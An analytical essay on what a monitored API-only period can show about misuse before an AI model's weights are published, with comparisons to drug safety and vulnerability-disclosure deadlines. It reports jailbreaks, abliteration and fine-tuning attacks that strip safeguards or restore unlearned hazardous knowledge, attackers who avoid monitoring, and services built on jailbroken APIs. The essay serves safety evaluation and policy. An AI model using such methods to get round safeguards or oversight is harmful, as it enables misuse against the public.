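Surgeons face a similar problem when no patient has yet died from a new operation. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the "rule of three", which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained in 1983. If none of n patients suffers a complication, surgeons can be 95 per cent confident that its risk is at most 3/n.

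The rule estimates the largest risk that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of seeing no cases. If each patient has a risk p, the chance that none of n patients is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n when n is larger than 30. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of an injured blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

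If a window closes with no recognised attempts, the rule limits the expected number of recognised attempts, rsT, to about 3, so the rate of attempts, r, could be as high as about 3/(sT). For example, if a provider recognises half of all serious attempts and sees none in 23 days, people could still be making up to about 95 a year.

That figure is an upper limit, not an estimate. Using it to calculate expected deaths would probably give far too high a number. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious limits can backfire in later decisions, and recommends combining the data with whatever else is known about the risk.

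Bayesian reasoning does this by starting with a prior, the probability that someone gives to a claim before seeing the new evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that people will make one serious attempt a year, and a 90 per cent chance that they will make none. Six months then pass in silence. If r is 1, the chance of this was 78 per cent, and if r is zero, it was 100 per cent. The new probability that r is 1 is:

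(0.10 × 0.78) / (0.10 × 0.78 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.08

Half a year of waiting has reduced the analyst's estimate from 10 to 8 per cent. The table shows results for other windows, again with s = 0.5.

| Silent window | Attempts a year still possible at 95% confidence | Chance that r = 1, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | About 200 | 9.9% |
| 23 days | About 95 | 9.7% |
| Six months | About 12 | 8.0% |
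| Nine months | About 8 | 7.1% |
| Six years | About 1 | 0.6% |

Detecting no misuse is much more informative when the misuse would be common. If the analyst had instead given a 10 per cent chance to 100 attempts a year, 23 days without a detection would have reduced that chance to about 0.5 per cent. In the original example, one confirmed attempt would prove that r is not zero, however short the window.

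The same arithmetic limits laboratory tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the evidence in a clean result by dividing the result's probability if the risk is high by its probability if the risk is low. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence. Six silent months in the example give a ratio of 0.78. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 520 test prompts. For comparing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with one of 1 in 2,000, Kaur calculates almost the same ratio, 0.77. For comparing 1 in 100 with 1 in 200, the ratio is about 0.07, which is strong evidence of the lower rate. For the rarest harms, Kaur recommends that the field stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

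### A comparison with drug safety

Drug researchers use the rule of three too, but they usually know how many people they have observed. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a painkiller study with a planned enrolment of 1,250 patients. If none of them had developed liver problems, the researchers could have been 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 2.4 in 1,000. But they expected 16 cases among such patients, so they added a comparison group to help them tell whether the drug was to blame. An AI provider that wants to know a model's marginal risk needs a comparison too, such as the rate of similar attempts on a model that people can already download.

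*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests asking two questions about any study that reports no side effects: how thoroughly did the researchers look, and how many patients did they follow, for how long? In a closed window, the first question is about s and the second is about the number of users and T. The staff of a drug trial can answer both fairly well because they enrol and examine the patients.

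It is harder to estimate how common a side effect is once a drug is on sale and researchers depend on what doctors and patients choose to report. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators advise companies not to use the rate of such reports to classify a side effect's frequency. Tips from outsiders about AI misuse have the same weakness, since nobody knows how many cases go unreported.

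A provider does know roughly how many accounts it has, so it can calculate a limit per user. If it has 10 million users, recognises half of all attempts and sees none in 23 days, at most about six users in 10 million made a serious attempt. This rate is far lower than 2.4 in 1,000 and would be excellent for a side effect such as liver damage, which harms only the patient who has it, but one successful biological attack could kill a great many people. Dividing by the number of users also makes the result sound more reassuring, although the limit is still six attempts in 23 days, or about 95 a year.

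### When the assumptions fail

Attempts may come in bursts, for example after somebody publishes a new jailbreak. Suppose there are 12 attempts a year and the provider recognises half of them. If the attempts are independent, a 23-day window has a 31 per cent chance of revealing at least one. If all 12 tend to come within a few days of each other, in one burst a year on average, the chance falls to about 6 per cent. Clustering could also help the provider if malicious users rush to try every new model, because the first few weeks would then reveal more than the formula predicts.

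Slow projects reduce detection power further. Clymer and colleagues count something as an attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it. If investigators needed two weeks of activity to recognise such a project, an 11-day window could not reveal any that began at the model's launch. A 23-day window would have only nine useful days, and its detection power would fall from 3 per cent to about 1.2 per cent.

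The harm from a slow project may also come after the window has closed. Clymer and colleagues simulated a jailbreak that suddenly defeated all of a model's safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to rise above the developer's threshold, because attackers needed time to carry out their plans. A company that keeps its model behind an API can use those months to repair the safeguards or restrict access. If a developer publishes the weights after 23 days, with the same delay, most of the danger comes when it can no longer do either.

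A released model also stays in use for much longer than any window. Even if people continued to make only one serious attempt a year, the chance of at least one in the five years after release would be 99 per cent. The number of requests matters too. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that is likely to comply wrongly with one prompt in 100 million. A million-prompt test would probably include no such prompt, while ten billion prompts after deployment would include about a hundred.

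The rate of attempts may rise too. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the number of attempts with and without AI by multiplying the number of attackers by the number of attempts each makes. If AI doubled the number of attackers and tripled the number of attempts each made, there would be six times as many attempts. The paper's models generally predict an increase, although they predict a decrease in a scenario involving highly capable spies. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) considers it likely that AI will increase the number of attempts at catastrophic terrorism. So even a provider that measured r perfectly during the window could underestimate it for later years.

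### Counting precursors and near misses

Serious attempts are rare, but many more people may ask an alarming question or start a dangerous project and give up. A provider can count these precursors, along with near misses that its safeguards stopped. If there were 50 recognisable precursors a year for each serious attempt, and monitoring caught half of them, the provider would have a 79 per cent chance of detecting at least one precursor in a 23-day window.

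Some historical evidence suggests that failed plots far outnumber successful ones. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares recorded chemical and biological plots with those that caused mass casualties and treats 2 per cent as a reasonable upper bound for one of its mass-casualty thresholds.

To estimate the number of serious attempts from precursors, the provider has to know how many precursors there are for each serious attempt. Suppose it sees one precursor in 23 days. Its best estimate would be 32 precursors a year, but a single case is compatible with anything from about one to 177. Even if there are exactly 50 precursors for each serious attempt, that range implies between 0.02 and 3.5 serious attempts a year.

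The ratio of precursors to serious attempts is unlikely to stay fixed. A capable model might help people continue when they would once have given up, leaving fewer precursors for each serious attempt. The developer is worried about this effect, and a ratio taken from the past would not reflect it. Precursors are also harder to interpret than confirmed plots. The scientists whose chikungunya proposal Anthropic blocked may have had no harmful intent, and counting such cases as near misses would exaggerate the danger.

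### Pooling several providers' data

Providers could also combine their records. In the original example, one company would need about six years to have a 95 per cent chance of recognising an attempt, but 12 companies with similar services could collect six years' worth of observations in six months. Combining records could also let them link parts of a project that an attacker had spread over several models, which would increase s.

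*Missing data as data* illustrates the value of wide coverage with burglary. If 99 per cent of a city's residents report no burglaries, burglary is probably rare there. The same answer from only 10 per cent would be much less convincing. A pool of AI providers has a similar gap if it leaves out a major company, and it cannot cover people who run downloaded models on their own machines.

Pooling works only if the providers agree on what counts as a serious attempt, recognise a similar share of such attempts, and avoid counting one attacker with accounts at four companies as four independent attempts. Most importantly, the models have to be similar. Years without reports of catastrophic misuse of weaker models provide little evidence about a new model that is the first able to help with a particular weapon.

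Public incident databases are an easier way to pool evidence. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites one that lists 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. The paper treats an absence of incidents as only weak evidence for relaxing limits on AI development, and notes that someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose. The databases also don't record how many people used each model without incident, so they are of little use for calculating incident rates.

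### Planting test attempts

Undercover testers would let a provider measure s instead of guessing it. Suppose its monitoring team finds ten of the testers' 20 attempts. The best estimate of s is then 0.5, with a 95 per cent range of about 0.27 to 0.73. After 23 days with no detections, the upper limit on the rate of real attempts would be somewhere between 65 and 175 a year, depending on s. Even if the team found all 20 test attempts, it could still be missing up to about 15 per cent of such attempts, by the rule of three.

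Planted attempts make the provider's calculation more accurate, but they make real misuse more likely to be detected only if the provider uses the results to improve its monitoring. The method also assumes that real attackers are no better at hiding than the testers. Clymer and colleagues set demanding conditions for a related exercise, in which a red team tries to get harmful answers past a model's safeguards. The testers should be more competent on average than the novices they imitate, have at least as many resources and earn large sums for succeeding. Experts then have to allow for tactics that the testers cannot legally use, such as some ways of getting round identity checks.

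### Extrapolating from ordinary requests to rare ones

A developer can also study how close a model comes to failing on requests that it handles safely. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make use of the fact that a model's answers vary. A model might refuse the same request 999 times and comply on the next attempt. They call the chance of a harmful answer the request's elicitation probability, p. Their main method has four steps:

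1. Estimate p for each of several hundred test requests.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which makes very small probabilities easier to compare.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot them against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the points will often lie close to a straight line.
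4. Extend the line to predict the highest score in a much larger set of requests.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to predict the probability for the most dangerous request among 10,000 to 90,000. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when 900 requests were used to predict the result for 90,000. The predictions were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method.

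These are good results for predicting something that the test set does not contain. But the experiments relied on the assumptions that later requests would resemble earlier ones and that attackers would not adapt to the model. Schwarzer and Niekum add that the line has to stay straight beyond the tested requests, and that the sample has to include the kinds of request that will cause the worst failures. They tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic in a public dataset, predicting how likely a model was to begin its answer with an offensive word. The prediction for the worst prompt was too low for all 11 models. A developer could similarly underestimate the risk if no skilled attacker used its model during the window.

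The method also cannot estimate r. It predicts how a model will respond to a large number of requests, but not how many people will want to build a weapon. If it predicts that one dangerous request in 10,000 will succeed, the developer still needs to know whether to expect ten such requests or ten million. The forecast no longer applies once an attacker fine-tunes the published weights.

Two other methods make rare failures more common and then correct for the change. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed how much a single try can miss. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when they took its most likely answer to each, but to 74 per cent at least once in 10,000 tries. They then altered models to make harmful answers more likely, and weighted each answer according to how likely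 the original model was to produce it. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling. The method works only if the altered model produces the same kinds of harmful answer as the original. Each estimate also applies to only one wording of a request, and rewording it can change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) reverse the effect of safety training step by step until failures are common, then extrapolate back to estimate the trained model's failure rate. They could estimate rates as low as one in 100,000 from about 1,000 labelled answers, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. They have to assume that the trend they measure where failures are common still holds where they are rare. The method also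 requires the models from before and after safety training, which a developer has.

Records of ordinary use can also help predict how often a new model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour generally differed by less than a factor of five, but one prediction for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. The method assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. It can also miss rare failures, since a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of one million. But a developer with logs from an earlier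 model can estimate the rates of common failures before it serves the new model to anybody, so it does not need a closed window to find them.

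## Whether behaviour behind an API predicts behaviour after release

Even in a short window, a developer can count common misuse such as simple fraud. A very low count predicts little such misuse after release only if the users, the safeguards, the model and the uses stay much the same once the weights are public, and all four tend to change.

### People who stay away

Someone planning a crime can avoid the provider's logs by waiting for the weights, and the wait is short if the developer has already announced a release date. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3, it promised the weights within about ten days, so a careful criminal had little reason to ask the hosted model for anything incriminating.

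It is hard to say how many attackers avoid hosted models. Antipov (2026), in *Хакеры массово бойкотируют ChatGPT, Claude и Gemini*, reports that hackers are shunning the three best-known hosted services because they are too restrictive for their purposes. Other evidence suggests that many attackers still use hosted models. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, describes prompt logs that Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected from attackers' own computers. The attackers were using Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, all of which rely on cloud models. Google found that Xanthorox, a service that criminals sell as an independent model, actually relies on jailbroken commercial APIs.

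These findings are compatible, because careless attackers can use hosted models while careful ones avoid them. The Talos logs come from people who had chosen cloud tools, so they cannot show what share of attackers chose other tools.

A provider could attract warier users by asking for less identification, but bans would then be harder to enforce. Investigations like Talos's are a better partial remedy because they do not depend on the provider recognising the attacker. But they cover only machines whose logs investigators can obtain, and few attackers will have adopted a new model within its first three weeks.

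### Requests that the safeguards suppress

Safeguards change what people ask for. A user who gets three refusals may give up, leaving a log that looks like idle curiosity, even though the same person might have gone on to build something if the model had answered.

Those refusals can disappear soon after release. Audnai, a developer who uploads modified models to Hugging Face, claims that one version of GLM-5.3 refuses 7.5 per cent of harmful requests (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Mistral had measured a refusal rate of 87 per cent for the original on malicious cyber requests. The figures come from different tests, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

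Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) show in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that a developer who tests a model only with prompts, however clever, can miss much of what lies behind its safeguards. They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, forget hazardous biology. The original model answered 70 per cent of a set of multiple-choice questions on the subject correctly. The best version from each method scored between 24 and 32 per cent, not far from guessing.

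The strongest prompt-based attacks raised these scores to at most 39 per cent. When the researchers altered the models' weights or internal calculations, seven of the eight models' scores recovered to between 57 and 71 per cent. The eighth reached 36 per cent, but that model had also lost much of its ability to write fluently. Fine-tuning took no more than 16 training steps and 128 examples, and a single step raised six of the eight models' scores by more than 25 percentage points.

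A developer that had served one of these models through an API could therefore have watched skilled people attack it for weeks and still concluded that the knowledge was gone. Che and colleagues tested 65 versions, and on 64 of them the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the best prompt-based attack. It also did at least as well as a private prompting attack from the UK's AI Security Institute on 60 of them. Fine-tuning is thus a fairly cautious test even for a model that will stay behind an API.

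All these models came from one small model that had already learned the hazardous material, so larger models may behave differently. The results also provide little evidence about a model that never saw this material in training. But they are strong evidence that failed jailbreaks do not prove a dangerous ability is missing.

Giving vetted testers a less moderated model, as Mistral did with Large 4, removes part of this gap, because the testers can find out what the model does when it complies with a request. But they still work mainly through prompts, and the provider cannot learn from their requests what criminals would ask for. Uninvited users can reach only the guarded model on the public API until the weights are released. After that, large numbers of them can use an unguarded model, but the provider has no logs of that use.

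### A model that keeps changing

The released model may differ from the one the provider observed behind the API. Mistral Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, rose from 28 to 41 per cent between preview and release. If a criminal project failed during the preview because the model could not complete a long coding task, the released version might have completed it.

The developer can freeze the model during the API period so that its logs come from the version it will publish. It then cannot fix any faults it finds, because retraining would produce a different model from the one it observed.

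Testing again after each change takes less work than starting a new window. It works well if the developer knows which abilities might have changed, but further training can produce abilities that nobody planned. Mistral reported that the preview of Large 4 was useful for analysing malware and writing rules to detect attacks, neither of which it had explicitly trained the model to do. Repeating old tests will not reveal a new ability that they do not cover, and it cannot replace weeks of public use. A developer that makes a large change late in the window would need a second public phase to learn how people use the changed model.

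Freezing the model helps only until other people get the weights and can change them. Stokel-Walker found Audnai advertising an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 11 November 2026, about a week after Moonshot published the original. Casper and colleagues point out that even benign fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour, so a company that trains a model on its own customer records might unintentionally weaken the safeguards.

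### Uses that need the weights

Some misuse does not happen during the waiting period because the tools it requires do not exist yet. In September 2022, a month after Stability AI published Stable Diffusion, a tool called DreamBooth let users use three to five photographs to teach an image generator to depict a particular person. Kamachee and colleagues write that until then, people had mostly used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of celebrities. With DreamBooth and similar tools, they could target anyone who had a few pictures online.

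A longer beta test would probably not have revealed this danger. DreamBooth alters the model, so outsiders could use it on Stable Diffusion only because they had the weights. Stability AI could have anticipated the danger by running a hosted fine-tuning service and watching whose pictures customers uploaded. But people invent new tools when they can experiment freely, which a hosted service does not allow.

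Users can also give a model information that its developer left out of training. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues kept material on biological threats out of a model's training data. The model could still answer questions about such threats when the researchers gave it a textbook or paper containing the answer. A provider can watch for users doing this only while it hosts the model.

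In security, the largest change after release may be how much of an operation people entrust to a model. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but that a private AI agent could help with many tasks at once. An attacker could manage teams of agents as they break into a network and extend their access. If Saxe is right, scattered API requests for help with single tasks are a poor guide to what organised groups would do with their own model. His argument is a forecast, and criminals would also need working infrastructure and ways to launder money.

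### Open-weight language models after release

Plenty of evidence shows that people remove the safeguards from published language models. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". Abliteration means finding and disabling the part of a model that makes it refuse requests. The makers of one GLM-5.3 derivative say they built it for offensive cybersecurity and have tested it on writing ransomware and programs that record keystrokes.

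The number of such models is poor evidence of harm. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that the resulting model simply answers questions, and security professionals have good reasons to want such a model. But the uploads show that skilled users are already sharing modified models with everyone else.

GLM-5.3 also shows that a restricted testing period can miss problems or leave them unfixed. Z.ai tested the model with selected security partners for two weeks. A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the US government's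 Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also singled out GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities earlier in September.

Z.ai's partners could probably have tried some of these techniques during the two weeks, so they could have found this weakness before public release.

Confirmed attacks that depended on an open-weight language model are harder to find. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes attackers who built an AI agent to take over models that other people had left exposed. They used the models to steal login details and mine cryptocurrency. Such attackers can exploit any exposed model, open-weight or not, so the case is evidence of demand for unsupervised models more than of harm from publishing weights.

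Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, considered the lack of confirmed harm important. More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed, and argued that even releasing an open-weight version of Claude Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. Critical vulnerability disclosures then surged in late October, in what some people called "Black October". Lambert largely stood by the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), but was less comfortable with the word "fine".

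The surge in vulnerability disclosures is inconclusive. Defenders disclose vulnerabilities so that software makers can fix them, so more disclosures do not necessarily mean more attacks. The disclosures also do not show which models people used to find the flaws. Lambert also cites an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. That is a serious capability, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page.

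No hosted phase clearly predicted behaviour after release. GLM-5.3's hosted phase excluded the people most likely to misuse the model, and Moonshot has not published what it learned about misuse from its own hosted phases.

### Sexual deepfakes, where there is more to count

Misuse of image and video generators is more visible, because people share the results and the modified models online. Kamachee and colleagues compared ten families of open-weight video generators by counting search results in several online communities. They used sexual content in general as a stand-in for non-consensual content, which is harder to identify, so their figures indicate which models people favour but don't measure the number of victims.

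A few models dominated the search results. Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 16 per cent of the model search results in ordinary Reddit forums and 40 per cent in sexual ones. Mochi 1, a less popular model, accounted for 4.4 per cent in the ordinary forums and 0.2 per cent in the sexual ones. On Civitai, a site where people share modified models, Wan 2.x accounted for 62 per cent of the results for sexual models.

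None of the ten developers' technical reports mentions a staged release or testing a model under fine-tuning. Researchers therefore have almost no API-only periods to compare with the kind of misuse they can count best.

Training data predicted behaviour after release better than behaviour behind the API did. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 1.x on web images that included pornography, then filtered out adult content for version 2. Three searches for sexual images on Civitai returned at least 179,345 results for version 1.x and 128 for version 2. They returned more than 300,000 for a later model, SDXL, and Kamachee and colleagues believe that Stability AI had resumed training on sexual content by then. People had other reasons to avoid version 2, which was also worse at depicting celebrities and imitating artists, but those reasons probably don't explain such a large difference. Stability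 AI knew how it had filtered the data before it served the model to anyone.

Behaviour behind an API does not always predict even later behaviour behind an API. In November 2025, Kamachee and colleagues found that Grok Imagine, xAI's hosted video generator, accounted for a smaller share of the sexual discussion in their Reddit sample than of the ordinary discussion. The ratio of the two shares was 0.58, compared with 1.39 for Wan 2.x. In late December, people began using Grok's image-editing feature on a large scale to make sexual images of others without consent, producing up to 7,751 an hour. The November figures covered only video, so they were not a failed forecast of this misuse. But the episode shows how quickly reassuring findings about one feature can become irrelevant when people start misusing another.

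### Why an alarm counts for more than silence

Most differences between a hosted and a published model lead the provider to see less misuse through the API than would occur after release. Users wary of being monitored stay away, and filters discourage some others. A provider that sees serious misuse anyway usually has little reason to expect less after release. Misuse may fall among people who depend on a cheap, convenient service and lack the hardware to run the model themselves, but other companies often host open-weight models soon after release.

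Suppose a provider detects ten attempts at some kind of fraud during the API period and wants to predict the number in an equally long period after release. It has to allow for people who avoided the API, requests that the safeguards discouraged, changes to the model and new uses. If each of these four factors could multiply the number by anything from one to three, the forecast would range from 10 to 810. Despite this wide range, the provider would know that the problem is real.

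If the provider had seen no attempts, multiplying by these factors would still give zero. The provider would have to start instead from the largest expected number that is plausible after seeing none, which is about three by the rule of three. Multiplying that by 81 gives a range from zero to about 243, which is too wide to be of much use.

The table compares how a developer's beliefs should change if the waiting period produces an alarm and if it does not. It assumes that the developer initially sees a 20 per cent chance that a certain kind of misuse will become a problem after release. It also assumes that, if the misuse will not become a problem, the waiting period has a 2 per cent chance of producing a false alarm.

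| Chance that the window reveals the misuse if it is coming | Belief after silence | Belief after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 56% |
| 30% | 15% | 79% |
| 90% | 2% | 92% |

Supporters of closed windows can point to the last row. If most abuse comes from unskilled people who don't worry about monitoring, it will very likely appear during the window, so seeing none is good evidence that it will be rare after release. The logs from Talos, the jailbroken services and the large numbers of accounts that providers ban all suggest that there are many such people. For spam and simple fraud, this is a good argument if the API is open to the public and the provider counts blocked requests.

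The argument is weaker for abuse that unskilled people cannot commit until someone builds a tool for them. Before DreamBooth, someone without technical skill could not easily have made a realistic sexual image of a classmate with Stable Diffusion. The argument fails for a careful attacker who waits for the weights, and the first row is closer to that case. An alarm in that row is also weaker evidence, because real alarms are so rare that nearly half of all alarms are false.

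Warnings of misuse or dangerous abilities can come from closed models as well as the model awaiting release, because closed models usually reach the same abilities first. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that closed models were four to seven months ahead of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in cyber skills, which is much longer than most waiting periods before weights are released. Reporters already use such evidence. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* begins with the misuse of Claude, a closed model, in ways that could support biological weapons.

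A developer of open weights can learn from these alarms only if the other company publishes them. The developer also has to account for the closed model's stronger safeguards. The attacks that usually worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude, so a blocked request in Anthropic's logs might have succeeded on the open-weight model.

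## Time for defenders and the precedent of vulnerability disclosure

Even if an API-only period reveals little about misuse, defenders can use the time to protect their systems. Thinking Machines cites the precedent of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which security researchers privately tell a software maker about a flaw before publishing it. Researchers have done this for more than 25 years but still disagree about how long the private period should last. In November 2026, Google and Anthropic both announced that they would cut it sharply because AI has made flaws much easier to find.

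### From private report to publication

Suppose a researcher discovers that an attacker can take over a phone by sending it a specially made image. Disclosure then goes through roughly the following steps, which match the phases in CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*:

1. The researcher sends the maker a private report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw.
2. The maker confirms that the flaw is real and judges how serious it is.
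3. The maker's programmers write and test a fix, called a patch, or find another way to limit the damage.
4. The researcher or the maker publishes a description of the flaw.
5. Users install the patch, with encouragement from the maker.

If the maker doesn't answer, the researcher can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains that the centre checks the report, tries to reach the maker, and starts planning publication 45 days after its first attempt.

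CERT/CC (2000) introduced the 45-day limit in October of that year and applied it whether or not a patch existed. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* defends the figure as a compromise. Large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet, so a shorter limit would not make them much faster. But if a flaw stays unpublished, other researchers who find it may release it themselves to force the maker to act. CERT/CC publishes sooner if attackers are already using a flaw, and later if the fix requires a change to a technical standard. When the rule was new, the security expert Alan Paller objected that "the bad guys don't need 45 days", according to Government Technology.

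Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has always allowed more time. In 2015, shortly after publishing flaws that Apple and Microsoft had not fixed within its 90-day deadline, it added a 14-day grace period for software makers with a patch almost ready, as MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported. From 2020 it waited the full 90 days even if the maker finished a patch early. A year later it began a trial that gave users another 30 days to install a patch before the team published the details, as described in ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*.

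### The deadlines shrink in 2026

Project Zero has now dropped the extra 30 days because a patch already reveals the flaw. Attackers can compare the patched program with the old one to work out what was wrong, and Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, thinks it reasonable to assume that they need no time to do this. Silvanovich also writes that the team finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Attackers with similar tools are more likely to find the same flaws while the makers are still working on patches.

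Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) came out three days later. Anthropic reports flaws that its models find in other people's software, and it too sees more cases of several parties finding the same flaw.

| | CERT/CC | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old deadline | 45 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| New deadline | No change announced | 60 days from February 2027, 30 days from January 2028 | From January 2027, 30 days for flaws rated high or critical and 45 for the rest |
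| Extra time for users to install a patch | None specified | None (previously 30 days) | 30 days (previously 45) |
| Does severity affect the deadline? | In extreme cases | No | Yes |

Project Zero's disclosure deadline was originally twice as long as CERT/CC's, but by 2028 it will be shorter. Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether to keep a vulnerability's details private for a while after the patch comes out. Project Zero's position seems right for skilled attackers, who can study the patch themselves. Withholding the explanation for a month may still slow down less skilled attackers, though less so as models improve.

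Lang (2026) of Red Hat, a company that distributes the Linux operating system, goes further in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* and advises treating any flaw found with a language model as already public. The Decoder describes a case that supports this view. Researchers had agreed to keep a flaw secret, but within hours other people independently found and published the same kind of flaw. No Linux distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

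Google's *M-Trends 2026* report, as cited in CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, puts the average time from disclosure to attack at minus seven days, meaning that attacks typically start before a patch exists. This average covers only flaws that were attacked, and most flaws have no known attacks. It shows that a determined attacker can often exploit a flaw before defenders can patch it, but a typical flaw may still stay private for some time.

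Project Zero is shortening its deadline in stages because the vendors it consulted worried about a sudden change. Some feared having to fix the bugs Project Zero reported before more serious ones. A vendor that could not meet a deadline might also stop trying.

### The economics of a deadline

The economic case for a deadline is that software companies tend to fix flaws more slowly than would be best for everyone, because they bear only part of the harm those flaws cause. If criminals use a flaw to empty a customer's bank account, the customer and the bank lose money, while the software company may lose only some of its reputation. But the company pays the whole cost of a quick fix, which takes programmers off other work. The economists Arora, Telang and Xu modeled this problem formally and concluded that a public body should shorten the private period to push companies to fix flaws sooner.

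A simplified version shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that producing a patch in t days costs K/t, so halving the time doubles the cost, and that each day of delay adds an expected harm of h. The total cost to society is K/t + ht, which is lowest when:

t = √(K/h)

A company that bears only a fraction a of the harm will minimise K/t + aht instead, so it will take 1/√a times as long. If it bears a quarter of the harm, it will take twice as long as it should, for example 90 days instead of 45.

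A deadline for publishing a flaw gives the company more reason to fix it quickly, because customers will learn after that date if the company left them exposed. But if the deadline is too short for the company to meet, attackers will learn about the flaw before anyone can patch it. The best deadline therefore gives the company a limited time to fix the flaw.

Under the same formula, K/h has to fall to a ninth of its old value for the best deadline to fall from 90 days to 30. This would happen if attackers became three times as likely to find a flaw and patches took a third as much work to write. Anthropic argues that AI has changed both, since models can help to write patches as well as find flaws, but it does not publish figures showing whether the changes are this large.

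Some evidence suggests that makers respond to deadlines. Security Magazine quotes Project Zero as saying, when it announced its 2020 policy, that 97.7 per cent of the flaws it reported were being fixed within 90 days. But Project Zero had no comparison group of similar flaws reported without a deadline, and companies may take its reports unusually seriously because the team is famous.

### Giving defenders a model instead of a bug report

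The developer of a capable model can follow the outline of this process, although the details are quite different. The developer tells selected organisations first, they repair what they can, and then the developer makes the model more widely available.

| | A flaw in one program | A model that can find flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Who hears first? | The program's maker | Organisations that the developer selects |
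| What do they receive? | A description of the flaw | A tool that may find thousands of flaws |
| What can they fix? | That flaw | Whatever they find and have the staff to repair |
| What limits the time? | The researcher's deadline | The developer's plans and its competitors' progress |
| What does publication give attackers? | Details of a flaw that usually has a patch | A tool for finding flaws that have no patch |

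CERT/CC's policy allows it to give early warning of a vulnerability not only to the product's maker but also to outside experts, companies whose products are not affected, and operators of critical infrastructure that may be at risk. An AI developer could choose similar groups as early users of its model.

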